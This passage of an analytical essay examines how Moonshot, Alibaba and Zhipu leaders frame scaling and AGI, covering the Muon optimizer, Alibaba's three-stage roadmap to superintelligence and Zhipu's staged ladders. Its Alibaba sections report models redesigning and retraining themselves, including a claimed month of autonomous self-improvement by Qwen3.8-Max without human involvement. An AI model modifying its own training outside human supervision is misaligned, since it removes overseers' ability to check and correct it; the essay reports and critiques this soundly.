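Doubling k reduces the data term by about 18 percent, just as doubling the text would. This matters a good deal to a company that cannot find twice as much text. One of Moonshot's methods was to have models produce synthetic data from good sources. According to ThakiCloud's *Yang Zhilin's Vision*, a summary of one of Yang's 2025 interviews, this involved rephrasing scarce high-quality text while preserving its content.

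The other method was Muon, a new optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training). Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and showed that it worked on small language models. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) adapted it to larger ones in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, which Yang co-authored.

Most of a language model's parameters belong to matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. After each batch, the training software calculates a gradient for every matrix. This is a table of the same shape that gives the effect on the error of a small change in each parameter. Muon adds the new gradient, G, to a fading record of earlier ones:

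M_t = 0.95 M_(t−1) + G_t

Like Muon, AdamW, the standard optimizer, keeps a record of past gradients. It sets each parameter's step size separately, according to how large that parameter's recent gradients have been. Muon works on the whole matrix of accumulated gradients, M, at once. Any matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain independent directions and Σ gives the strength of each. If a few directions are much stronger than the others, an update proportional to M will mostly change the model along those. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths equal, which leaves UVᵀ.

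Liu and colleagues explain that this stops the parameters from learning along only a few dominant directions. A rare pattern in the text may contribute only weakly to the gradient, but Muon gives it as large a step as a common pattern. This would explain how a model could learn more from the same token, though the case for Muon rests more on measured results than on this intuition.

Calculating U and V exactly at every step would take too long. Muon instead scales M down so that no strength exceeds 1, and then repeats the following operation five times, where X is the current matrix:

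X → 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

Each round keeps the directions the same and changes each strength x to 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. Very small strengths more than triple in a round, while the negative term limits the growth of larger ones. Two directions that start with strengths of 0.1 and 0.01 finish at about 0.71 and 0.70. These values are only roughly 1, but Liu and colleagues found that the greater accuracy of ten rounds did not produce a better model.

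They also found that the original version of Muon lost some of its advantage as models grew. Some parameters became so large that the computer's number format could no longer store them precisely. The researchers added weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. They tested this by training a model with 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens. The original Muon learned faster at first, but the version with weight decay ended with a lower error than the original or AdamW.

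Their second change corrected the size of the steps. In a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical change that Muon makes to a parameter is 1/√max(A,B), so large matrices would learn too slowly. Multiplying by √max(A,B) removes the difference, and a further factor of 0.2 makes the steps about as large as AdamW's. The full update is:

W_t = W_(t−1) − η(0.2√max(A,B) O_t + λW_(t−1))

W is the matrix of parameters, O is M after the five rounds, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay.

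With these changes, Muon matched AdamW's performance with about 52 percent of the computation when both used the best balance of model size and data for their budget. Moonshot rounds this to a twofold gain in efficiency. For a model of fixed size, computation is proportional to the number of tokens, so training on one token with Muon improves the model roughly as much as training on two with AdamW. By the 2022 formula, doubling the computation removes about a tenth of the reducible error.

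Other researchers agree that Muon helps, but their estimates vary. *Muon* (2025) also found that the optimizer needed 48 to 52 percent of AdamW's computation. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found much smaller gains. It traces part of the gains reported elsewhere to poor settings for AdamW, and finds that better settings alone could double the speed of one commonly used baseline. The best new optimizers were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on models below a billion parameters, and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

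A gain that fades as models grow would fit poorly with Yang's rule that a good algorithm makes scaling work better. But *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports an advantage that stays at about 1.4-fold from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, provided that researchers adjust the settings properly as the model grows. The twofold figure is probably too high, because the two comparisons that tuned AdamW most carefully found advantages between 1.1-fold and 1.4-fold. All these models are much smaller than K2, and a direct test at K2's size would mean training K2 twice.

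DeepSeek evidently thought the gain worth having, since the update rule for its V4 model, as given in *MeqMuon* (2026), includes Moonshot's corrections with a factor of 0.18 instead of 0.2. Muon also adds little computation. When NVIDIA measured training speed on K2, the graphics chips did about 2 percent less work per second on the model itself with Muon than with AdamW. Other companies may find Muon harder to adopt, though. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to K2's small matrices and partly to luck, because the training software of the time stored data in a way that suited Muon.

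Muon made training unstable when Moonshot scaled it up to K2, because the scores that a model uses to decide which earlier tokens to pay attention to grew out of control. Moonshot added a mechanism called QK-Clip, which reduces the parameters that produce these scores when the scores get too large. K2 then trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in error.

### Why Yang counts efficiency as scaling

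At the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing on 25 March 2026, Yang said that building large models essentially means turning more energy into intelligence (Li 2026, *2026中关村论坛*). He called scaling the foundation of all past progress in AI, but said the contest was over how efficiently energy is converted, not just over adding energy or chips. A week earlier, at Nvidia's GTC conference, he had named token efficiency, long context and swarms of agents as three things to improve together. According to Huanqiu, he expected the gains from all three to multiply.

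If intelligence depends on energy multiplied by efficiency, then Muon adds to it just as more chips would. Geopolitechs reports that Tang Jie made a similar suggestion in January, which was to measure how much intelligence a company gains per unit of resources. Tang presented this as an alternative to brute-force scaling, whereas Yang calls it scaling, so they disagree partly about what the word "scaling" means.

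The two factors still differ, because a company with enough money can double its computation and then double it again, but it cannot simply buy a higher k. Once k has risen from 1 to 2, raising it to 4 takes another invention like Muon, and no scaling law predicts when anyone will make one.

### From the AGI-Next keynote to Kimi K3

Yang's keynote at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026 is available in English only as a summary by ChinaTalk. He argued that better token efficiency and longer context would together produce stronger agents. He said the transformer replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running memory, mainly because the transformer predicts much better in long texts. On short texts, the two perform much more similarly. Agents need long contexts because they accumulate a record of everything they have done.

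Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the compute it needs rises steeply with length. Moonshot's Kimi Linear architecture replaces much of this with a method that uses less compute and keeps a fixed-size summary. Yang said it was six to ten times as fast and, for the first time, better than standard attention on long tasks.

He also said that future models would need more "taste", because intelligence, unlike electricity, is not interchangeable, and tokens from different models are not equivalent. In 2024 he had predicted that AGI would become as interchangeable as electricity, but only after 50 years. Two months after the keynote he was treating tokens as a common measure again, and suggested in China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work* that the tokens AI agents generate could become equivalent to GDP. If taste matters,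 a company needs to know what kind of intelligence it is producing as well as how much, and he has not proposed a scaling law for taste.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 at the end of January, after training it on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. The company also scaled the number of agents that could work on a task in parallel and increased the variety of specialized agents, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026).

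K3 followed in July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens, and each token passes through 16 of its 896 experts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the model as the latest step in a "sustained push at the scaling frontier" and estimates that it is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computation into intelligence. Moonshot credits the gain to the new architecture, training methods and data together, so it is unclear how much came from further work on Muon.

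Besides the gains in efficiency, K3 activates more than three times as many parameters per token as K2. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* contrasts K3 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which activates 49 billion, and concludes that Moonshot thinks pretraining has to catch up. In November 2024, Yang expected the leading models to use up most of pretraining's remaining potential within about a year. Either he was too pessimistic, or the gains in efficiency have made further pretraining worthwhile.

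Moonshot acknowledged at the launch that K3 was weaker overall than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026) notes that K3 does very well at programming and complex agent tasks but less well in ordinary text conversation. One might expect this from a company that chose to scale practice on long tasks.

Some outside evidence supports the belief that size still matters. *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial certification exams, compares nine open-weight models and reports a correlation of 0.82 between total parameters and score. But the largest models may also have had the best data and engineers, and an exam that depends on factual knowledge favours models with more room to store it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size as K3, scored 3.5 points higher because Moonshot had trained it further after pretraining.

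### What would count against the belief

Yang has applied the word "scaling" to longer contexts, reinforcement learning, a better optimizer, teams of agents and larger models. Like Tang's "scaling the unknown", this use of the word is so broad that it makes his belief in scaling very hard to refute. When one method stops working, he can always name something else to scale, which is how he could announce a plateau in November 2024 and see no need to revise his view.

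He could meet the objection by counting an improvement as scaling only if researchers can predict its effect in a large model from a trend in small ones. Scaling laws are useful because they allow such predictions before anyone pays to train the large model. Each of his claims could then fail separately. The claim about Muon would fail if its advantage disappeared in large models, and the claim about long context would fail if models could read a billion tokens but not use them. The rule about generality is also a prediction, since a diffusion model that reached AGI would refute it.

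That would still leave his larger belief that there will always be something else to scale. He bases it on history, saying in 2024 that scaling was the only thing that had really worked in 70 or 80 years of research. That record is a reasonable guide to what to try next, but far from a guarantee. The belief would look much weaker if more computation, data, practice and memory all brought almost nothing for several years. The plateau he described in 2024 might have been the start of such a period, but progress continued.

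Yang's view of AGI makes the belief harder to test in one respect. In 2024 he compared his work to driving towards snow-capped mountains without knowing what was inside them. By 2025 he was saying that the mountain might have no end, and he added, "I hope it has no end." The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook* says that he expects AGI to arrive one benchmark at a time, and compares it to the steam engine, which took a century to reorganize the economy. In an article for People's Daily, Yang similarly writes that solving one problem often leads directly to the next.

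This fits his belief in scaling quite well, since the 2022 formula has no point at which AGI begins. But if there is no such point, nobody can show that scaling has failed to reach AGI. People can only check whether models keep improving and whether particular forecasts come true.

In February 2024 Yang told Tencent News that the next milestones were a single general architecture for every kind of data and an AI that keeps improving without human data. He expected both to take two to three years, so these two forecasts are nearly due, in February 2027 at the latest.

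## Alibaba's 2025 roadmap to superintelligence

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, regards AGI as a step toward superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people and improves itself. At the company's annual Apsara cloud conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025, he said that AGI "now appears inevitable" and that superintelligence would follow. He divided the route to superintelligence into three stages and placed the industry in the second. Wu also runs Alibaba Cloud, and he argued in the same speech that the world would need a handful of enormous AI clouds.

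Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) has the fullest English text of the speech. Wu spoke in public, so his words are much less in doubt than Liang Wenfeng's leaked remarks, though accounts of the speech still differ on some points.

### AGI as a starting point

Wu defined AGI as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities. *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争* (李, 2025) reports that he called AGI a "certain event" (确定性事件) and ASI Alibaba's ultimate goal. The wording on AGI is a little firmer than in the English transcript, where AGI only "appears" inevitable.

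His evidence was the speed of progress and the amount of money behind it. In about three years, he said, AI had gone from high-school level to PhD level and had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Companies had invested more than $400 billion in AI in the past year, and he expected the total over the next five years to exceed $4 trillion. This makes further progress likely, but it doesn't make AGI inevitable, because more investment may not produce an ability that nobody knows how to build.

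Liang won't call a system AGI unless it can learn continually. Wu puts continual learning in his third stage, on the way from AGI to ASI. Wu's definition of AGI is therefore easier to meet than Liang's, which may explain some of Wu's confidence.

Wu also said that the goal of AGI was to free people from 80 percent of routine work. A shorter translation of the speech, published with Afra's commentary in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, says that AGI "will" free people from as much as 80 percent of routine tasks, which is a forecast rather than a goal. *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Investment, Sees AGI as Starting Point*, a news report by zhangxinyue (2025), says he predicted that AGI could automate up to 80 percent of existing jobs, which is far more drastic. If half of an accountant's work is routine, freeing her from 80 percent of it removes 40 percent of her work, and she still has a job. Wu did not explain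 where the figure came from.

### The three stages

| Stage | What the AI learns from | What it can do | What leads to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence of intelligence: "learning from humans" | Human knowledge in digital text | Hold a conversation, answer questions, reason in several steps | Learning to use tools |
| Autonomous action: "assisting humans" | Mostly knowledge that people have summarized | Break a goal into steps, use and make tools, write software | Connection to most real-world activities and their data |
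| Self-iteration: "surpassing humans" | Raw data from the physical world and feedback on its own actions | Retrain and redesign itself | Early ASI, which is the end of the roadmap |

Wu said the internet made the first stage possible by putting nearly all human knowledge into digital form. He compared the move to the second stage to the point in human evolution when people began to make tools.

Wu acknowledged that the agents of 2025 were at an early stage and mostly handled short, standardized tasks. He thought longer tasks would depend above all on coding. An agent that can program can make the tools it lacks, and can in principle do the work of a whole engineering team. Wu said that such agents could "in theory" solve infinitely complex problems, and he called better coding a necessary step towards AGI. The claim about infinitely complex problems is too strong even by his own account,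 because he argues for the third stage on the grounds that AI lacks information that programming can't supply.

He thought agents and robots might one day outnumber people. As they spread, they would connect AI to most of the world's activities and the data these produce, preparing the way for the third stage. But he gave no test for when the second stage ends and no dates for any of the stages. He also didn't make clear where AGI comes in, though it presumably arrives during the second stage or at its end.

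### Why the third stage needs raw data

Wu observed that AI had progressed fastest in writing, mathematics and programming. He said this was because people had created all the knowledge in these fields and expressed it in text, so a model trained on text learns from the original material. In most other fields, the text is a summary of something else. A model can learn from an engineer's report only what the engineer noticed and thought worth recording. Wu argued that to go beyond human knowledge, AI needs direct access to the data from which people drew their conclusions.

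Wu gave the example of a car company's chief executive planning next year's model. The executive relies on customer surveys and long internal discussions, and Wu said the task would also be difficult for an AI system that had only the surveys. With all the underlying data from the vehicles, he said, it could design a far better car than people would through discussion. He saw a precedent in autonomous driving, where engineers had moved from writing rules for the car to letting it learn directly from sensor data.

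Wu's example supports part of his argument. The company might learn from the cars' data that drivers never use a feature they praised in a survey. But the data covers only existing cars, so the company can't learn from it whether people would pay for a feature no car has. To find that out, the AI would have to try something and see what happened. Wu did say that AI must continuously interact with the real world, but his example includes only observation.

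Another explanation for the rapid progress in mathematics and programming is that a machine can check the answers. If this matters most, raw data from factories and roads will help less than Wu expects, because more data does not by itself show which of a model's new designs are good. Progress in writing somewhat supports his view, since no machine can reliably judge an essay.

The other requirement for the third stage is self-learning. Wu expected models to build the infrastructure for their own training, improve their data and upgrade their own architecture. They would also learn from use. "Every interaction will act as fine-tuning," he said, with feedback adjusting the model's parameters. Liang treats learning on the job and AI research as separate steps and argues that the first will lead to the second. Wu treats both as self-learning, although a model that learns from its customers might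 still be unable to design a better model.

Wu asserted the most important steps in this part of the roadmap without evidence. He said models would become able to build their own training as they absorbed more data from the physical world, but did not explain why more data would do this. He assumed that learning from every interaction would improve a model, although some feedback is wrong and some users are malicious. He also assumed that the improvements would accumulate until AI surpassed people, although each round might bring less improvement than the last. He called the point at which AI surpasses people the singularity, and expected technological progress after it to become faster than anyone can imagine.

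He asked how people would live alongside an intelligence greater than their own, and answered, "We are optimistic about the future." He then talked about productivity. Ten hours of work might produce ten or a hundred times as much as before, he said, and each person might have the equivalent of 100 graphics processors working for them. He compared ASI to electricity, which multiplied people's physical power. The comparison leaves out what makes ASI worrying, which is that it could redesign itself.

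### How the roadmap leads to Alibaba Cloud

Wu drew two conclusions about the future of computing, and both suit Alibaba's business. The first was that large models would become the next operating system. People would give instructions in ordinary language, agents would replace programs, and the model's context would serve as its memory. Anyone could create an application by describing it, so he expected the number of potential developers to grow from tens of millions to hundreds of millions.

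Wu said Alibaba published its Qwen models openly because it wanted them to be the "Android" of this era. Google gives Android away and earns money from services that people use on it. For Alibaba, the equivalent service would be computing power.

Wu also concluded that a "super AI cloud" would be the next computer, on which this operating system would run. If each person has dozens or hundreds of agents working around the clock, those agents will need millions of chips in huge data centres. He thought perhaps only five or six platforms in the world would be able to supply that much computing power. He presented Alibaba as one of the few companies with the necessary range of technology, from chips to models, and said it would spend more than the RMB 380 billion it had already promised.

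Wu also said that Alibaba Cloud's data centres would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, which is growth of about 26 percent a year. He said in the same speech that token consumption was doubling every two to three months, which would multiply it by 16 to 64 in a year. So either he expected growth in token consumption to slow soon, or he was counting on each token to take much less energy.

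Wu's two conclusions don't fit together perfectly. He called the current practice of using models over the internet "primitive" and compared it to the time when many terminals shared one mainframe. He expected future models to run on all kinds of devices, with lasting memory and the ability to update themselves. Yet he expected cloud networks to deliver the vast majority of AI's output. Devices could handle the light work and leave the rest to the cloud, but the more they can do, the less computing power Alibaba will sell.

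According to Afra, the speech was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence, and Wu believed in it. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's editor, also found Wu sincere, but thought the growth of the cloud business and the mood of investors explained the speech better than his sincerity did. The English account of the conference that Alibaba (2025) published five days later covers the operating system, the data centres and the new models but doesn't mention AGI, ASI or the three stages, so Alibaba evidently thought it could present its products to foreign customers without them.

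### What changed between 2024 and Wuzhen

Wu was less specific at the 2024 conference, where he said generative AI's greatest potential lay in "taking over the digital world and transforming the physical one", rather than in one or two new phone apps, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025). This is close to what he later called autonomous action. By 2025 he had added a stage in which AI surpasses people and improves itself.

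KrASIA also points out that the roadmap resembles a six-level scale from Google DeepMind that ends with "superhuman". But DeepMind's levels rank how well a system performs compared with people, while Wu's stages also describe how AI learns. His claim is therefore more specific and easier to get wrong, because AI could reach a superhuman level without the raw physical data he considers essential.

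On 7 November 2025, six weeks after the Apsara speech, Wu presented the stages again at the government-backed World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The transcript in zhangxinyue (2025), *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*, has the same three mottos about learning from, assisting and surpassing humans. But Wu now called the second stage the transition towards AGI and the third the realization of ASI, which roughly settles where AGI belongs in the sequence. In September he had said only that the industry was in the second stage, but now he placed it at the "very beginning" of that stage. In the transcript Wu says only that the transition had begun, although the article's introduction says that AGI had become "a present reality".

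He also sounded more cautious about ASI at Wuzhen, where he called it "far in the future". At Apsara, he said the path to it was "becoming clearer before our eyes", and he linked the growth of Alibaba's data centres up to 2032 with welcoming the ASI era. The statements are compatible, since the path to a distant goal can be clear, but listeners at the two events probably came away with different ideas of how soon to expect ASI.

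The audience may explain the change. Wu opened the Wuzhen speech with the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which aims for a new stage of "smart" economic and social development by 2035, and said this goal was within reach. The plan is mostly about putting AI to use. Matt Sheehan, an analyst whom Afra quotes, notes that it does not cite AGI as the driver of the changes it calls for. If Wu wanted to connect his roadmap to superintelligence with this plan, he had good reason to stress the stage in which AI assists people.

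### Lin Junyang's more cautious view

Lin Junyang, then Qwen's technical lead, agreed with much of this roadmap but was far less certain of success. At the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, he said that an agent that works for a long time has to evolve while it works. It must also decide for itself what to do, because people will give it only general instructions. He thought this was achievable if researchers kept improving the underlying model, for example through scaling.

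Lin also shared Wu's view that AI needs contact with the physical world, and gave a better argument for it. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that agents mostly interact with computers, and gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its results were impressive, he said, but had not directly transformed drug development, because people still have to run physical experiments to get feedback. An experiment can show what happens when one changes something, which the records in Wu's car example cannot. Lin hoped that AI would one day direct robots to run these experiments, and expected some progress within the year and more over the next three to five years.

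Lin did not yet see any acceleration. He said that AI was developing linearly, and that even ChatGPT had looked like linear growth to people who worked on large models. A small improvement in coding can create a lot of economic value, so progress feels exponential to users. Lin's view doesn't contradict Wu, who expects the great acceleration only after the singularity, but it gives no sign that self-improvement was beginning.

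Lin was similarly modest about memory, which Wu's operating system would need. He said Qwen's memory could recall past events, but calling him by name every time did not make a model seem very smart. He thought it would take at least another year for memory to make an AI system feel like a real person.

The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin called this a dangerous question and eventually said 20 percent, adding that even this was "already very optimistic". Yao Shunyu of Tencent, on the same panel, thought the probability was quite high. Lin worried mainly about the American advantage in computing power and Americans' greater willingness to take risks. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their computing power into research on next-generation models, while delivery commitments left his own side with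 little to spare for it. Wu sees the cloud business as the foundation of Alibaba's AI research, but when chips are scarce, the two compete for them.

Lin also recalled a missed opportunity to combine Alibaba's work on chips and models. In 2021, the company's chip designers asked him whether AI models would still use the transformer architecture in three years, since a new chip would take that long to produce. He replied that he didn't know whether he would still be at Alibaba by then. Neither side understood the other's work, and they did not pursue the idea. The transformer was still the standard design in 2026, and Lin said he deeply regretted not having pushed the chip team harder. Wu cites Alibaba's control of both chips and models as a great strength, but in this case the two teams failed to work together.

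### What Alibaba said and changed in 2026

Lin left Alibaba about two months after the summit. In March 2026 the company created a business group, Alibaba Token Hub. Wu runs it directly, and it must carry out his roadmap. In June Alibaba merged its large-model division with another laboratory to form Token Foundry. On the eve of the September conference, it announced that Liu Dayiheng (刘大一恒) was in charge of Qwen's language models at Token Foundry, according to *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* (叶, 2026).

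At the Apsara conference on 22 September 2026, Wu emphasized supplying intelligence more than the stages of its development. 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026) contrasts his 2025 message that AGI was only a starting point with his new message that intelligence was becoming a commodity. Wu estimated that machines did less than 3 percent as much thinking as people, and predicted that they would eventually do 1,000 times as much as people. It is unclear what unit could be used to compare the two.

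He also predicted that machines would do 99.9 percent of cognitive work, the same share he estimated they already do of physical work. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reports both this figure and the thousandfold one, but they are the same forecast. If machines think 1,000 times as much as people, they do 1,000 out of every 1,001 parts of all thinking, or 99.9 percent. This is not an increase on the 80 percent figure from 2025, which referred to work that people would no longer have to do. Machines could reach 99.9 percent by doing a vast amount of new thinking while people went on thinking as much as before.

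Wu said that the defining products of the AI era had yet to appear, and compared AI coding to electric lighting, an early use of electricity that came before most household appliances. This is more tentative than his 2025 claim that large models would replace today's operating systems.

Alibaba also set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. Goldman Sachs, cited by 叶, estimated existing capacity at about 5 to 6 gigawatts, so the target requires growth of roughly 22 to 26 percent a year. That is about the same pace as the tenfold rise in energy use Wu had announced a year earlier. If Alibaba had around 2 gigawatts in 2022, the two targets are nearly the same. Wu said customers wanted more computing power than the industry could supply and that worldwide shortages were limiting its growth, so the problem Lin had described in January remained.

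Alibaba announced that Qwen4 was in training and that Qwen4.5 and Qwen5 would grow to between 5 and 10 trillion parameters, up from just over a trillion in Qwen3-Max, its largest model in 2025. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026) says the aim is to handle longer and more complex tasks and move towards ASI. Wu added that a clever brain would not be enough, because AI must also understand sounds, images, expressions and movements. Zheng Bo (郑波), a technical vice president at Token Hub, predicted that within three years a single model would generate pictures, video and music and understand the world.

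Alibaba also still aimed to be the Android of AI. Wu counted more than 300 open Qwen models in 2025, and Li reports more than 460 by September 2026. One of them, Qwen3.8-Flash, already used the architecture planned for the next generation. Li credits the model's design with cutting training costs by nearly 90 percent.

The most important announcement concerned the roadmap's third stage, for which Wu now named recursive self-improvement as the specific path to superintelligence. In this process, a model finds its own weaknesses and runs experiments to correct them. Alibaba said its Qwen3.8-Max model had done this for a month without human involvement, designing its own training process, checking data, running experiments and diagnosing errors through 33 cycles. The new version scored 45, up from 40, on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Alibaba's press release,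 published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), attributes the gain to both this autonomous work and "post-training techniques", so it is unclear how many of the five points came from the autonomous work alone.

In two other experiments, the model improved the technology that AI runs on. In one, it spent more than 60 hours on the design of a chip component that carries data, and reduced the component's area by 42 percent. In the other, it adapted the software for running a new Qwen model to an unfamiliar Alibaba chip, and raised the output by 96 percent. Lin's team and the chip designers had failed to achieve this kind of cooperation between models and chips in 2021.

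These results make self-improvement more plausible than when Wu first described it, because he had no example then. But all three tasks took place on computers, where a model can run a test and measure the result, and none needed the raw data from the physical world that Wu had called essential to the third stage. Either AI can begin improving itself without that data, or what Qwen3.8-Max did is still some way from what he meant.

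The total gain also doesn't show whether each cycle made the model better at carrying out the next. If it did, later cycles should have brought larger gains than earlier ones, or the same gains for less computation. If most of the five points came early in the month, the model was probably using up the easy improvements, as a team of human engineers would.

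## Zhipu AI's staged path to AGI and its doubts about brute scaling

Zhipu AI, like Alibaba, describes the route to AGI as a series of stages. It is as committed to AGI as any of the five companies, but its founder, Tang Jie, doubts that making models bigger is a sensible way to get there. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, thinks the main obstacle keeps changing, and that a shortage of computing power is only one such obstacle.

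### How a university laboratory came to pursue AGI

Before he turned to language models, Tang was known at Tsinghua University for AMiner, a system for searching academic literature. In his keynote at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, he said that by 2019 his laboratory was doing well internationally in graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, which both deal with connected items. It stopped work on both and moved everyone to large models. According to ChinaTalk, the team wanted to know whether machines could think "even just a little bit" like humans, and it founded Zhipu in 2019 with the university's support.

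Zhipu still describes its purpose in these terms. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* gives "enabling machines to think like humans" as its sole objective since 2019. The company issued the document in March 2026 as Knowledge Atlas Technology, then its English name on the stock exchange. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, a translation of a 2026 conversation with the founder of the investment site Xueqiu, Zhang says that AGI has been the goal since the first day. But he also says that the company spent its early days mostly on academic applications, and that GPT-3, in 2020, made it see language models as a possible turning point. Tang dates the move to 2019. Both men were speaking after AGI had become a fashionable goal, so it is hard to tell how definite the plan was at the start.

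Getting a machine to think like a person is also a slightly different aim from getting it to do a person's work, which it might do by very different means. The first aim helps explain why Tang starts from the human brain when he looks for what models lack.

### Three versions of the ladder

The best-known version of Zhipu's route to AGI has five levels, L1 to L5. Zhang Fan, the chief operating officer, presented it in December 2024 at a conference held by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. He said OpenAI had already published a similar scale and Zhipu had its own understanding of the steps. The edited text of his speech (QbitAI, 2024) describes the levels as follows.

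| Level | Ability | How one would recognise it | Zhipu's position, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Language | The model can more or less pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with them | Already doing very well |
| L2 | Solving complex problems | It breaks a problem down and thinks it through, as OpenAI's o1 does | Some progress |
| L3 | Using tools | It fetches data from other software, or operates a phone, computer or car screen as a person would | Some progress, including an agent that operates devices |
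| L4 | Self-learning | It keeps gaining knowledge after it has caught up with the people who label its data | Attempting it with GLM-Zero and GLM-OS |
| L5 | Surpassing people | It can investigate scientific laws and the origin of the world | Not yet clearly defined |

Zhang Fan put self-learning before the last level because models improve as people label data for them. Once a model is as capable as those people, they have little left to teach it, and it needs another source of knowledge. This argument is a good one where a person has to judge the answer. In mathematics and programming, a machine can check the answer, so a model could overtake human experts there without first learning to teach itself everything else.

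By 2026 Zhang Peng listed different levels: learning and compressing knowledge, reasoning, self-learning, rudimentary consciousness and full consciousness. The new list omits tool use and has consciousness in place of surpassing people. Tang's keynote followed much the same sequence. Zhang put present models about halfway through self-learning and said they obviously lacked the human awareness that "I am me".

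The two highest levels would be hard to confirm. Zhang prefers to judge intelligence by behaviour, as Alan Turing proposed, but a chatbot can already write "I am me". A model might also do all of a person's work without being conscious, in which case no level on this scale would mark the arrival of AGI in the usual sense.

The company's newest set of stages is much more practical. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), issued in August under the new name Z.AI, lists chat, coding, agent, co-work and autonomous AI, with a threshold for each. A model moves from chat to coding when its results are verifiable, and from coding to agent when it can plan a long task and recover from its errors. Co-work begins when professionals are willing to review the model's work instead of redoing it from scratch. Autonomous AI begins when the model can judge whether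 its own output is correct and so pursue long-term objectives without supervision.

These thresholds are far easier to check than consciousness. A law firm, for example, could count how often its lawyers keep a model's draft rather than start again. Zhipu placed its work between coding and co-work. It considered coding finished, was testing co-work in cybersecurity, and had only just begun in law. The company also says that the stages can only be reached in order. This can be true at most within a single field, since Zhipu itself is at different stages in different fields.

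The top stage falls short of AGI as Zhipu defines it in the same document, which is the sum of human intelligence and should eventually produce original knowledge on a par with the theory of relativity. A system could run a warehouse for years without supervision and never have an original idea, so this definition is closer to the L5 of 2024. It is also more demanding than Zhang's description of superintelligence in September 2025, so by these definitions Zhipu could build superintelligence before AGI. Reuters (2025) reported his view that superintelligence might be available by 2030 but would probably surpass people only in some respects, and that the concept was too vague for a specific timeline.

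### From chat to coding

Tang told the January panel that Zhipu was among the first Chinese teams to build a chatbot in 2023. By the time it launched, in August or September, a dozen large models were already on the market, and none had attracted as many users as expected. Zhipu had predicted that chat would replace search, but Google survived by reinventing itself. In Geopolitechs' transcript, Tang concludes that chat alone doesn't solve real problems, and that the arrival of competitors such as DeepSeek ended the "chat wars".

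After intense internal debates at the beginning of 2025, Zhipu decided to focus on coding. In his keynote, Tang described a choice between teaching the model to think, with some coding added, and making it better at interacting with its environment. Zhipu began with thinking, then combined reasoning, coding and agent abilities in GLM-4.5 that July. Users found bugs in the games GLM-4.5 produced, which led the company to train its models in real programming environments.

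The *Interim Results Announcement* gives a more technical reason for the bet. Software engineering is the closest real-world match to what Zhipu calls verifiable intelligence, because the goal is clear and anyone can check whether the code runs and passes its tests. Reinforcement learning needs clear signals of this kind. Zhipu also expected a model that had learned to plan and recover from mistakes while programming to use those skills in other tasks.

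Zhipu's cybersecurity results offer some support for this theory. The company reports a score of 84.5 percent on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came behind both on ExploitGym. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on some tests of reviewing code and finding flaws, but was weaker at the more complex work of exploiting them. Cybersecurity is close to coding, though, because a machine can check whether an attack works by running the program. Law will be a harder test of the theory because there is no equivalent automatic check of whether a contract is well drafted.

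### What Tang would add to scale

At the summit, Tang criticized brute-force scaling mainly because the gains might not justify spending another one or two billion dollars. He also thought it was inefficient to retrain the base model and repeat the reinforcement learning every time. He believed innovation often happens when people invest heavily and stop seeing gains.

He expected some of that innovation to come from universities. A couple of years earlier, he said, companies had about a thousand times as much computing power as universities, but the gap had since shrunk to perhaps tenfold, and professors were now working on model architecture and continual learning. Tang is a professor whose company grew out of his laboratory, so this trend would suit him. He predicted a paradigm shift in 2026 and said Zhipu was working hard to lead it.

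He thought the gap with the United States might not have narrowed. Most American models are closed, he reasoned, so success among open models is weaker evidence of catching up than Chinese developers like to think. He did not claim that China had already found a cheaper way to catch up.

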